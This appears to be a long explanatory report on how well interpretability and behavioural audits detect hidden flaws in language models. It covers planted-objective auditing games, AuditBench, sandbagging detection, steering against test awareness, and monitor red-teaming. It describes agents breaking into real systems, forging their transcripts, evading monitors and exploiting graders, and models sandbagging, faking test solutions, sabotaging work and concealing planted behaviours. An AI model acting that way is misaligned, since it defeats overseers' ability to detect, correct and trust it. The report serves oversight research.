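Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data won the game 12–15% of the time. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the answer, and found some that attributed the habit to known reward-model biases. The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the game. It had features for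 individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them.

Agents that could search only the first-stage training text did well without an NLA, and adding one didn't help. Agents that could search all the training data did worse. They assumed the problem came from the later training and looked mainly there, although the documents that revealed it were in the first-stage text. NLAs did help these agents.

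An auditor of a real model could copy most of this set-up, but not the choice of layer. The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model biases. When NLAs were trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model, their output mentioned particular habits but never the reward models. Without that earlier work, an auditor might have to train NLAs at several layers and would not know which to trust. The NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found, and mainly helped to explain habits the agents had already seen.

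### Fifty-six models with fourteen behaviours

A success rate for one planted objective may not hold for another. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, and some fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the tests' expected answers into the code.

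The researchers made four versions of the model for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model to conceal it. They planted the behaviour with either conversations that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it. The resulting models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers rewrote those answers to reveal nothing and trained the models on the rewritten versions. For half of the models, they used a stricter method that also penalised the original answers.

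The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

Three of the tools bypass the model's usual chatbot behaviour. Text completion has the model continue plain text, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling forces it to begin its answer with words the agent chose. In the assisted versions, a helper model writes a varied batch of inputs and gives the agent all the results.

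| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools needs access to activations. The five white-box tools were an SAE, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which decodes an activation from the middle of the model as if it came from the end. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had made the model:

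| How the behaviour was planted | Secrecy training | Effect of white-box tools on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | Almost none |
| Documents | Stricter | Fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Stricter | Fell by 3.8 percentage points |

The researchers had tuned their tools on 12 models, all with the milder secrecy training, which may partly explain why the tools did worse on the rest. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group in the table and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, the agent succeeded less often with nine of the 12 tools than with ordinary chat, and no tool improved its success rate by more than 2.1 points.

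White-box tools made a large difference in some cases. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In the easiest group of models, the agent found it in one of 16 runs by chatting alone and in eight with the SAE, whose features for AI governance suggested what to ask about. The agent found it in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with assisted prefilling and assisted text completion. No white-box tool helped the agent find another behaviour, which was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. With assisted user sampling, the agent found this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with milder secrecy training. These models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of testing how the models treated such users.

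### Why a good tool may not help the investigator

Before the full trials, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Some tools that passed did not make the agent more successful, for at least three reasons.

Agents often left useful tools unused. In two-thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, they never used it. When they had prefilling, they often started the model's response with words it would probably have produced anyway. The helper model improved results largely by using these tools for them.

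Tools could also mislead the agents using them. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and agents spent their time following up these false confessions. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them. In half of these runs, the agents used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour.

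Relevant evidence did not always lead the agent to the right hypothesis. For the model that faked programming solutions, the SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never tested whether the model was writing the expected answers directly into its code. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

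The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable one might avoid some of these mistakes. The researchers also expect the helper model to provide less benefit as agents improve. Each success rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of tool and investigator, and an auditor who changed either would need to measure it again.

### Games that include harmless models

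The AuditBench agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark measures how often the agent identified that behaviour correctly. It cannot show how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a model that had none.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute. A red team trained some models to sandbag by underperforming on tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave harmless models odd habits to confuse the investigators. The investigators' most effective method was to train each suspect model on a single correct answer from the test, which restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. This training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

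Linear probes for deception also had some success, correctly indicating sandbagging in one model across many tests, but habits such as overusing double negatives set off false alarms. SAEs and probes trained specifically on sandbagging looked promising only after the game, when the investigators knew the answers. The AI Security Institute's own summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, adds that the promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get.

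Anthropic ran a similar test of its behavioural audits, without interpretability tools. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) made five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but had not been trained to hide it. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher who then had two hours to study the results sorted all five models correctly.

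The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of them, many showing milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. An auditor who received only the summary report would have missed those two.

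### What a clean result is worth

These detection rates make it possible to work out how much a clean audit should reassure anyone. Let $p$ be the probability of a hidden flaw before the audit and $d$ the probability that the audit detects a flaw that is there. Assume for now that it never accuses a sound model. The audit then comes back clean either because the model is sound, with probability $1-p$, or because it missed a flaw, with probability $p(1-d)$. These add up to $1-pd$, so the probability of a flaw after a clean audit is

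$$\text{remaining risk} = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

The table starts from a risk of 10%.

| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | Risk after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Upper limit for agents with neither an NLA nor training data | 9.7% |
| 15% | Best result with an NLA and no training data | 8.6% |
| 42% | Pooled agents in the game of Marks and colleagues | 6.1% |
| 58% | Best tool in AuditBench | 4.5% |
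| 90% | Invented | 1.1% |

The 15% probably understates how often an NLA-equipped agent would report something worrying. To succeed, the agent had to identify the cause of the model's habits, so a report that listed several harmful habits without explaining them would have counted as a failure even though it would have concerned an auditor.

Repeating the audit would help only if later attempts could find what the first missed. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of finding the flaw, at least one of ten attempts would find it 80% of the time. But if a tool always finds some kinds of flaw and never finds others, repeats add nothing. AuditBench suggests that audits fall between these two cases. Using only chat, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64.

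False alarms make a clean result less reassuring. If the audit wrongly flags a share $f$ of sound models, the formula becomes

$$\text{remaining risk} = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

If an audit detects 90% of flawed models, raising its false-alarm rate from zero to 50% raises the remaining risk from 1.1% to 2.2%. If it flags sound models as often as flawed ones, a clean result carries no information. In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the investigators flagged all three harmless models and one of the two sandbaggers, so the only model they did not flag was a sandbagger.

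A detection rate measured in a small trial is uncertain. If a method's true miss rate is $m$, its chance of catching 20 planted flaws out of 20 is $(1-m)^{20}$. That chance is still 5% when $m$ is about 14%, so a method with a perfect score could have a miss rate of 14%, and a clean audit could leave a risk of 1.5%. By the same standard, the researcher who caught three saboteurs out of three could have a miss rate as high as 63%.

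The 56 AuditBench models share 14 behaviours, and an investigator who recognises a behaviour in one model is likely to recognise it in the others that have it. Catching all 56 would lower the upper limit on the miss rate to about 5% if every model counted as an independent test, but only to 19% if just the 14 behaviours did. To reduce a 10% risk to 0.1%, a method would need to detect about 99.1% of flaws, and demonstrating that would require testing it on about 330 independent planted flaws without a miss.

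### The argument that finding nothing means little

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He is more hopeful that interpretability can show a model is misaligned than that a failed search can show it is not. He cites the tools' errors, the lack of known answers to check them against, and the long tail of messy special-case rules that models seem to contain. He guesses that deception would be in the cleaner part of a model but cannot be sure. Nobody knows whether understanding 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough.

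Anthropic's circuit-tracing researchers had reached the same judgement about their own method in March 2025. A month later Amodei was more hopeful, writing that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks and establish what dangerous knowledge a model has. To do either, developers would have to show that their tools had missed nothing relevant.

A commenter replying to Nanda suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the unexplained 0.1%, where deception might hide. Another commenter agreed in principle but said that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model they try to explain. Many pieces that each make sense could also combine into something nobody expected.

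Nanda expects neither interpretability nor behavioural tests to be highly reliable for systems far more intelligent than people. He wants to combine them, since even a weak tool helps if it catches problems the others miss. Suppose behavioural tests catch 60% of flaws, and an interpretability tool catches 15% of the rest. If the prior risk of a flaw is 10% and there are no false alarms, a clean result on both leaves a risk of 3.6%, compared with 4.3% for behavioural tests alone. This calculation assumes that the extra tool does not make the other tests worse, but on the AuditBench models with stricter secrecy training, white-box tools lowered the agent's success rate on average.

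### How closely planted flaws resemble natural ones

Some planted flaws are probably easier to find than real ones, which would make these detection rates too high. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow topic changes a small, readable part of its activations. A flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely. The model with the hidden objective was also trained on documents describing that objective, and its NLA output sometimes mentioned the fictional Oxford study. A real model might have a goal that no training document describes. For reasons like these, Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

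Other planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones. In the sandbagging game, the red team trained models directly to imitate a weaker model, so the models did not need to reason about when to underperform. A model that sandbagged on its own initiative might have to reason about this in writing, where a monitor could read it. But Taylor and colleagues note that such a model might also adapt to resist detection, and that a password-locked model may be unusually easy to restore to full performance.

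White-box tools might also compare better with behavioural tools on real models. One respondent to Nanda pointed out that companies put far more effort into making a chatbot sound friendly than researchers put into their planted models. The outputs of real models may therefore reveal less, which would make their activations relatively more informative. Nobody has shown this, but if it is true, AuditBench underrates white-box tools.

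An average can also hide which flaws a method misses. Bricken and colleagues tested an agent that searched broadly for bad behaviour, and it found seven of ten planted behaviours. A commenter noted that the misses included sabotaged research and faked programming solutions, which are among the more dangerous behaviours. AuditBench's scoring also gives an agent no credit for finding a real fault that Llama had before the researchers trained it, although finding real faults is the purpose of an audit.

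The gap in detection rates between the easiest and hardest groups of models in AuditBench is larger than the gain from its best tool, and nobody knows which group a future frontier model would most resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models made in many different ways. An auditor could then report a detection rate for each group and use the lowest to interpret a clean result. At the hardest group's average detection rate of 22.2%, a clean audit would lower a 10% risk only to 8%.

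## What inspecting real frontier models has found

Developers have also used interpretability tools on models they were about to release. Nobody planted the flaws in these models, so nobody knows how many there were. Anthropic has published the fullest accounts, mostly in its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, tests and risks.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

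Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into harmful actions. It took none of those actions, but in more than 80% of the scenarios its output included a suspicion that it was being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low deception rates.

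Anthropic wanted to know how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it did not recognise that it was being tested. Its researchers first looked for features that had grown stronger during training, a method called model diffing. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, these included features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety", both of which were active on a series of emails meant to lure the model into blackmail.

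The researchers then steered the model away from directions that they suspected carried the awareness. Some directions came from SAE features. Others came from simple contrasts, such as the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a blog post, gives the main figures from the card:

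| Model | Says it suspects a test | Takes the harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unchanged | Over 80% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, steered away from test awareness | Less often | 0–5% in most settings, 8–9% at most |
| Sonnet 4.5, steered in random directions | No drop | No increase |
| Its predecessor, unchanged | – | About 11% |

The control with random directions shows that disturbing the activations was not enough alone to cause the misbehaviour. The size of the effect is less certain, because a score of 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The 8–9% is also the highest result from several settings, so it probably overstates the typical effect.

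The steering may also have removed more than the model's awareness of being tested. Suppressing a feature for "rationalism and AI safety" might weaken some of what the model has learned about behaving safely, so misbehaviour could rise even if recognising the test had made no difference. This objection applies less to the contrast between real and fictional scenarios, since neither sentence mentions safety.

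Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* also describes a test that involved no steering. The researchers averaged each feature's activity over a transcript and used it to predict whether the model would voice suspicion. They then used the same features to predict whether the model would misbehave in the trials where it voiced none. Both predictions were better than chance, but weak.

A feature could pass this test by responding to words the model had already written, such as "this looks like a test", so the researchers repeated the analysis on the prompts alone. The predictions became even weaker. The features explain only a small part of why the model behaves well in one trial and badly in another.

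Anthropic concluded that recognition of tests had become more prominent inside the model during training and influenced its behaviour even when the model did not mention it. The researchers did not know the mechanism, but noted that it need not involve strategic deception, since recognising a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles. Whenever they tried to suppress this awareness, the model still behaved about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, or better.

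The company still judged Sonnet 4.5 very likely to be one of the most trustworthy models yet released, and recommended that white-box audits become standard in pre-release testing. It also cautioned that even a perfect understanding of the model's behaviour in contrived tests would probably not justify confidence about its behaviour in real use.

The study had some influence outside Anthropic. Neel Nanda used it as his first example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about Google DeepMind's change of research direction. For an auditor, the study is useful mainly because it changes how to interpret a behavioural result. The zero in the table is accurate, but it comes from a model that usually suspects it is being watched.

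### Claude Opus 4.6 and two puzzling behaviours

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) described using activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features to investigate particular behaviours during the model's audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in that audit.

In one case, the model sometimes replied in the wrong language, and the investigation led researchers to malformed training data. This is among the most convincing results from any system card, because anyone with access to the training files can check whether the examples are malformed without relying on an interpretability tool. The fault would be real even if the readout that led researchers to it had been wrong about the model's "thoughts". To confirm that the data caused the behaviour, an auditor could ask the developer to repair the examples, repeat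 that part of the training, and count how often the new model replies in the wrong language.

The other behaviour was that the model sometimes misreported the results of its tool calls. A transcript can prove that a report is false, but not why the model made it. The model might have lost track of the result, trusted its own calculation over the tool's, or represented the true result but reported something else. An attribution graph could help distinguish these explanations. If most of the influence on a reported number came from the model's own arithmetic and little from the tool's output, that would favour the second. But there is no training file to check the explanation against, so the conclusion depends on how far the graph can be trusted.

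Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies from the audit with other methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts. Prompt changes are the more independent check because they test a prediction about what the model will do, whereas two tools that read the same activations may share a mistake.

Anthropic also repeated the Sonnet 4.5 experiment on a wider set of tests, suppressing evaluation awareness during automated behavioural audits, tests of deception and sycophancy, and LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark. If suppression raised a model's LAB-Bench score, the model might have been hiding what it knew when it recognised the test.

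Overall, the card reports that Claude Opus 4.6 showed misaligned behaviour at a rate comparable to the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 was better at concealing sabotage and took risky actions without permission more often when operating a computer, but Anthropic decided that neither change was serious enough to affect its release.

Anthropic used interpretability tools to explain particular behaviours of Opus 4.6, but it relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey for one of the card's most important absence claims, that the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It did so because the model had exceeded most of the thresholds on the automated tests. None of the 16 people surveyed thought the model could do the job.

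An auditor reading such a card also has to check which version of the model each finding describes. Most of the evaluations used the released model, but some examples of behaviour came from earlier snapshots.

### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, has a section on white-box analyses. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. The SAE's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

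To find out which features mattered for an action, the researchers used gradient attributions. In its usual form, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's activity and $m$ is a measure of the output, such as the model's preference for one action over another. The derivative is the rate at which $m$ changes when the feature becomes slightly more active. If a feature has an activity of 4 and the derivative is 0.3, the formula estimates that removing the feature would lower $m$ by 1.2.

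The method is fast because one backward pass through the model gives the derivatives for every feature at once. But it assumes that the effect of changing a feature stays proportional to the size of the change, even when the feature is removed entirely. This can be far from true in a model with thresholds, so an important attribution still needs to be tested by removing the feature.

According to Anthropic's summary of its NLA research, Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was considering how to avoid detection. This is better evidence than a feature label alone, because researchers already had proof of the cheating and needed the readout only to suggest what the model was considering at the time. They would have had much less reason to believe the same readout in a transcript where nothing had gone wrong.

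In June, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) summarised the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to that summary, in coding environments where a model could easily exploit the grader, about 24% of training episodes showed signs that the model internally represented being graded, though it almost never mentioned this. In about 6%, it was actively trying to exploit the grader. The effect was on how the model presented its work, not on the code.

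The larger number is less worrying than it sounds, because a model in training really is being graded. The 6% matters more but is harder to check, because it combines a reading of the model's internal state with a judgement about its purpose. Both percentages may depend on how many tokens the researchers examined in each episode, as the NLA measure for Opus 4.6 does.

Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, according to the card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the models Anthropic released in November (cited in Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This finding is about performance, so it does not depend on correctly interpreting an activation. It adds a reason to want better internal tools, because an investigator who reads only the written reasoning could miss more of what led to an answer.

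### Explaining Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

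Lindsey says the interpretability team contributed to this assessment and to another about an incident in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the context drove its decision. Investigators could use logs to establish what the models did in these incidents, but whether the models had recognised that the targets were real is a question about their internal state.

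The finding that the models discounted evidence includes at least two claims, that the evidence was in the text they had read and that they registered it but continued regardless. Anyone with the transcript can check the first claim. A probe or a text readout could support the second, and an investigator could test it by making the evidence clearer or removing it, rerunning the model from the same point, and seeing whether its choice changed. Lindsey's team uses repeated sampling and changes of context in this way, as well as analysis of activations.

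"No attempt at concealment" is a claim that something did not happen. Logs and written reasoning are good evidence that the models took no visible steps to hide their actions. If an interpretability tool also detected no concealment in the models' internals, the value of that result would depend on how often the tool misses concealment.

Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it believed it was in a test, but in these incidents, models whose instructions said that everything was simulated attacked real companies. Detecting that a model believes it is being tested therefore doesn't show whether the belief will make it behave better or worse. An auditor would also need to know what the model regards as acceptable in a test, and that may differ between a blackmail scenario and a hacking exercise.

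### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

The largest outside investigation of a frontier AI incident had no evidence from model internals. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand why.

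METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists two main sources: more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and unedited written reasoning. Three people could not read that much text, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

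Henry searched METR's 91 pages for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. He also quotes METR's statement that it could not query the main model involved, an internal research model. OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not query the model either.

Access to the model would have mattered even after the event. Activations depend on the weights and the text, so an investigator with both can recompute them from a saved transcript, apart from small numerical differences. Without the model, METR could not do this. It also could not rerun an agent from a key moment with one message changed, a test that requires no interpretability tool.

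METR still made important findings from text alone. It established that about 1,200 agents communicated on the board and about 700 joined the attack. It concluded that the attack seemed aimed more at learning how the benchmark scored the agents' work than at stealing the answers. The agents planned openly, and hundreds of them discussed the same projects, which gave the investigators many accounts to compare.

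But the agents had also tried to alter the record. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they studied how to forge, edit or delete them. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained some successful forgery, all of it on a small scale. Internal evidence would not have solved this problem completely, because activations recomputed from an altered transcript would show how the model processes the altered text, not what it computed during the original run.

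OpenAI has since said that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. This suggests that the first failure was not using an existing monitor. The case for interpretability is weak here because the agents' plans were in plain text, but it is stronger for future models that write down less.

### Why Anthropic stopped putting full explanation first

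For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to break models into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that over the past year the team had moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier.

Part of the reason was that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was turning out to be practical. Lindsey also describes growing demand for the team's help. Claude and other systems had attacked real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needed to find the causes and explain them to the public. It also wanted to predict how training would shape future models.

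The other main concern is monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Mythos 5.2's ability to solve problems without written reasoning is one sign that monitoring may be getting harder. As another sign, Lindsey cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

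Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text. The team sees them as a way to catch problems that other monitors miss, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

This caution is understandable, because many of the claims in NLA descriptions are wrong. A monitor can be useful despite many wrong details if a real problem reliably changes the description in a recognisable way. But to make it a primary defence, Anthropic would need to know how often a real problem leaves the description looking normal, and it has few confirmed cases to measure that with.

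### What OpenAI and Google run

OpenAI uses a simpler kind of internal monitor, activation probes, to watch its own agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes these probes as layer 0 of a larger system. The layers above them are a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally people. Putting probes first makes sense because they take so little compute to run.

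The importance of the probes depends on how the layers connect. If each of the four automated layers saw only what the layer below had flagged, and caught 95% of the real problems that reached it, people would hear about only 81% of the real problems. Any problem the probes missed would never reach the stronger reviewers. A probe's mistake would matter much less if the reviewing model also checked traffic that the probes had not flagged. An auditor would therefore need to know the routing rules as well as each layer's error rates.

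METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring over three weeks in the summer of 2026. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that agents could avoid the monitors in several ways and that reinforcement learning runs had no monitoring when the test began. The lack of monitoring was unrelated to detector accuracy, since even a probe with excellent error rates detects nothing in a run where it is not switched on. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

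OpenAI does not treat evidence from a model's internals as its main reason for trusting the model. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) names three approaches: fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. The Astra system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, calls the model's underlying alignment the main protection against harm in a large public release, and describes monitoring as useful mostly for making misbehaviour more visible.

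Google's probes in Gemini products have the narrower purpose of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. This makes them easier to test, because Google could collect labelled examples of each kind of attack. OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitors are meant to detect misbehaviour by the model itself, for which labelled examples are much rarer.

### Who picks the cases and who can check them

The main strength of this evidence is that the problems were real, so researchers did not have to assume that a planted flaw resembled a natural one. But because nobody planted these problems, researchers have no known cause to check their explanations against. They can confirm that a model cheated, but not that they have correctly described its reasons.

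Developers also choose which cases to investigate and publish, and system cards rarely say how many cases were studied or how often the tools failed. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company studies 100 puzzling behaviours. Its tools give the right explanation for 20, a convincing but wrong one for 10, and nothing useful for the other 70. If the company publishes only the 30 convincing explanations, they will all look like successes, although a third are wrong, and readers won't see the 70 cases where the tools found nothing useful.

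Checking explanations against evidence from outside the tool reduces the share that are wrong. Malformed training data, or a steering effect that random directions do not reproduce, is much stronger evidence than a plausible description. Companies also don't always publish only the results that favour them. Anthropic could have published Sonnet 4.5's perfect score alone, but it also showed that the score partly depended on the model suspecting it was being tested.

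Outsiders can rarely repeat any of this work, because they lack the weights, the training data and usually the developer's dictionaries and readouts. Anthropic itself ran all the evaluations in the Opus 4.6 system card, except where the card names an outside tester. Researchers can test the same methods on open models, but this doesn't verify what the developer found in its own model.

Even METR's independent investigation of the Hugging Face break-in depended on the cooperation of OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact non-public information. METR's private report contained more than 100 extracts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public one to 30. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

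METR has since called for independent investigations that go further into causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions, and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and to require deep access, whereas the investigators in July could not send the main model a prompt.
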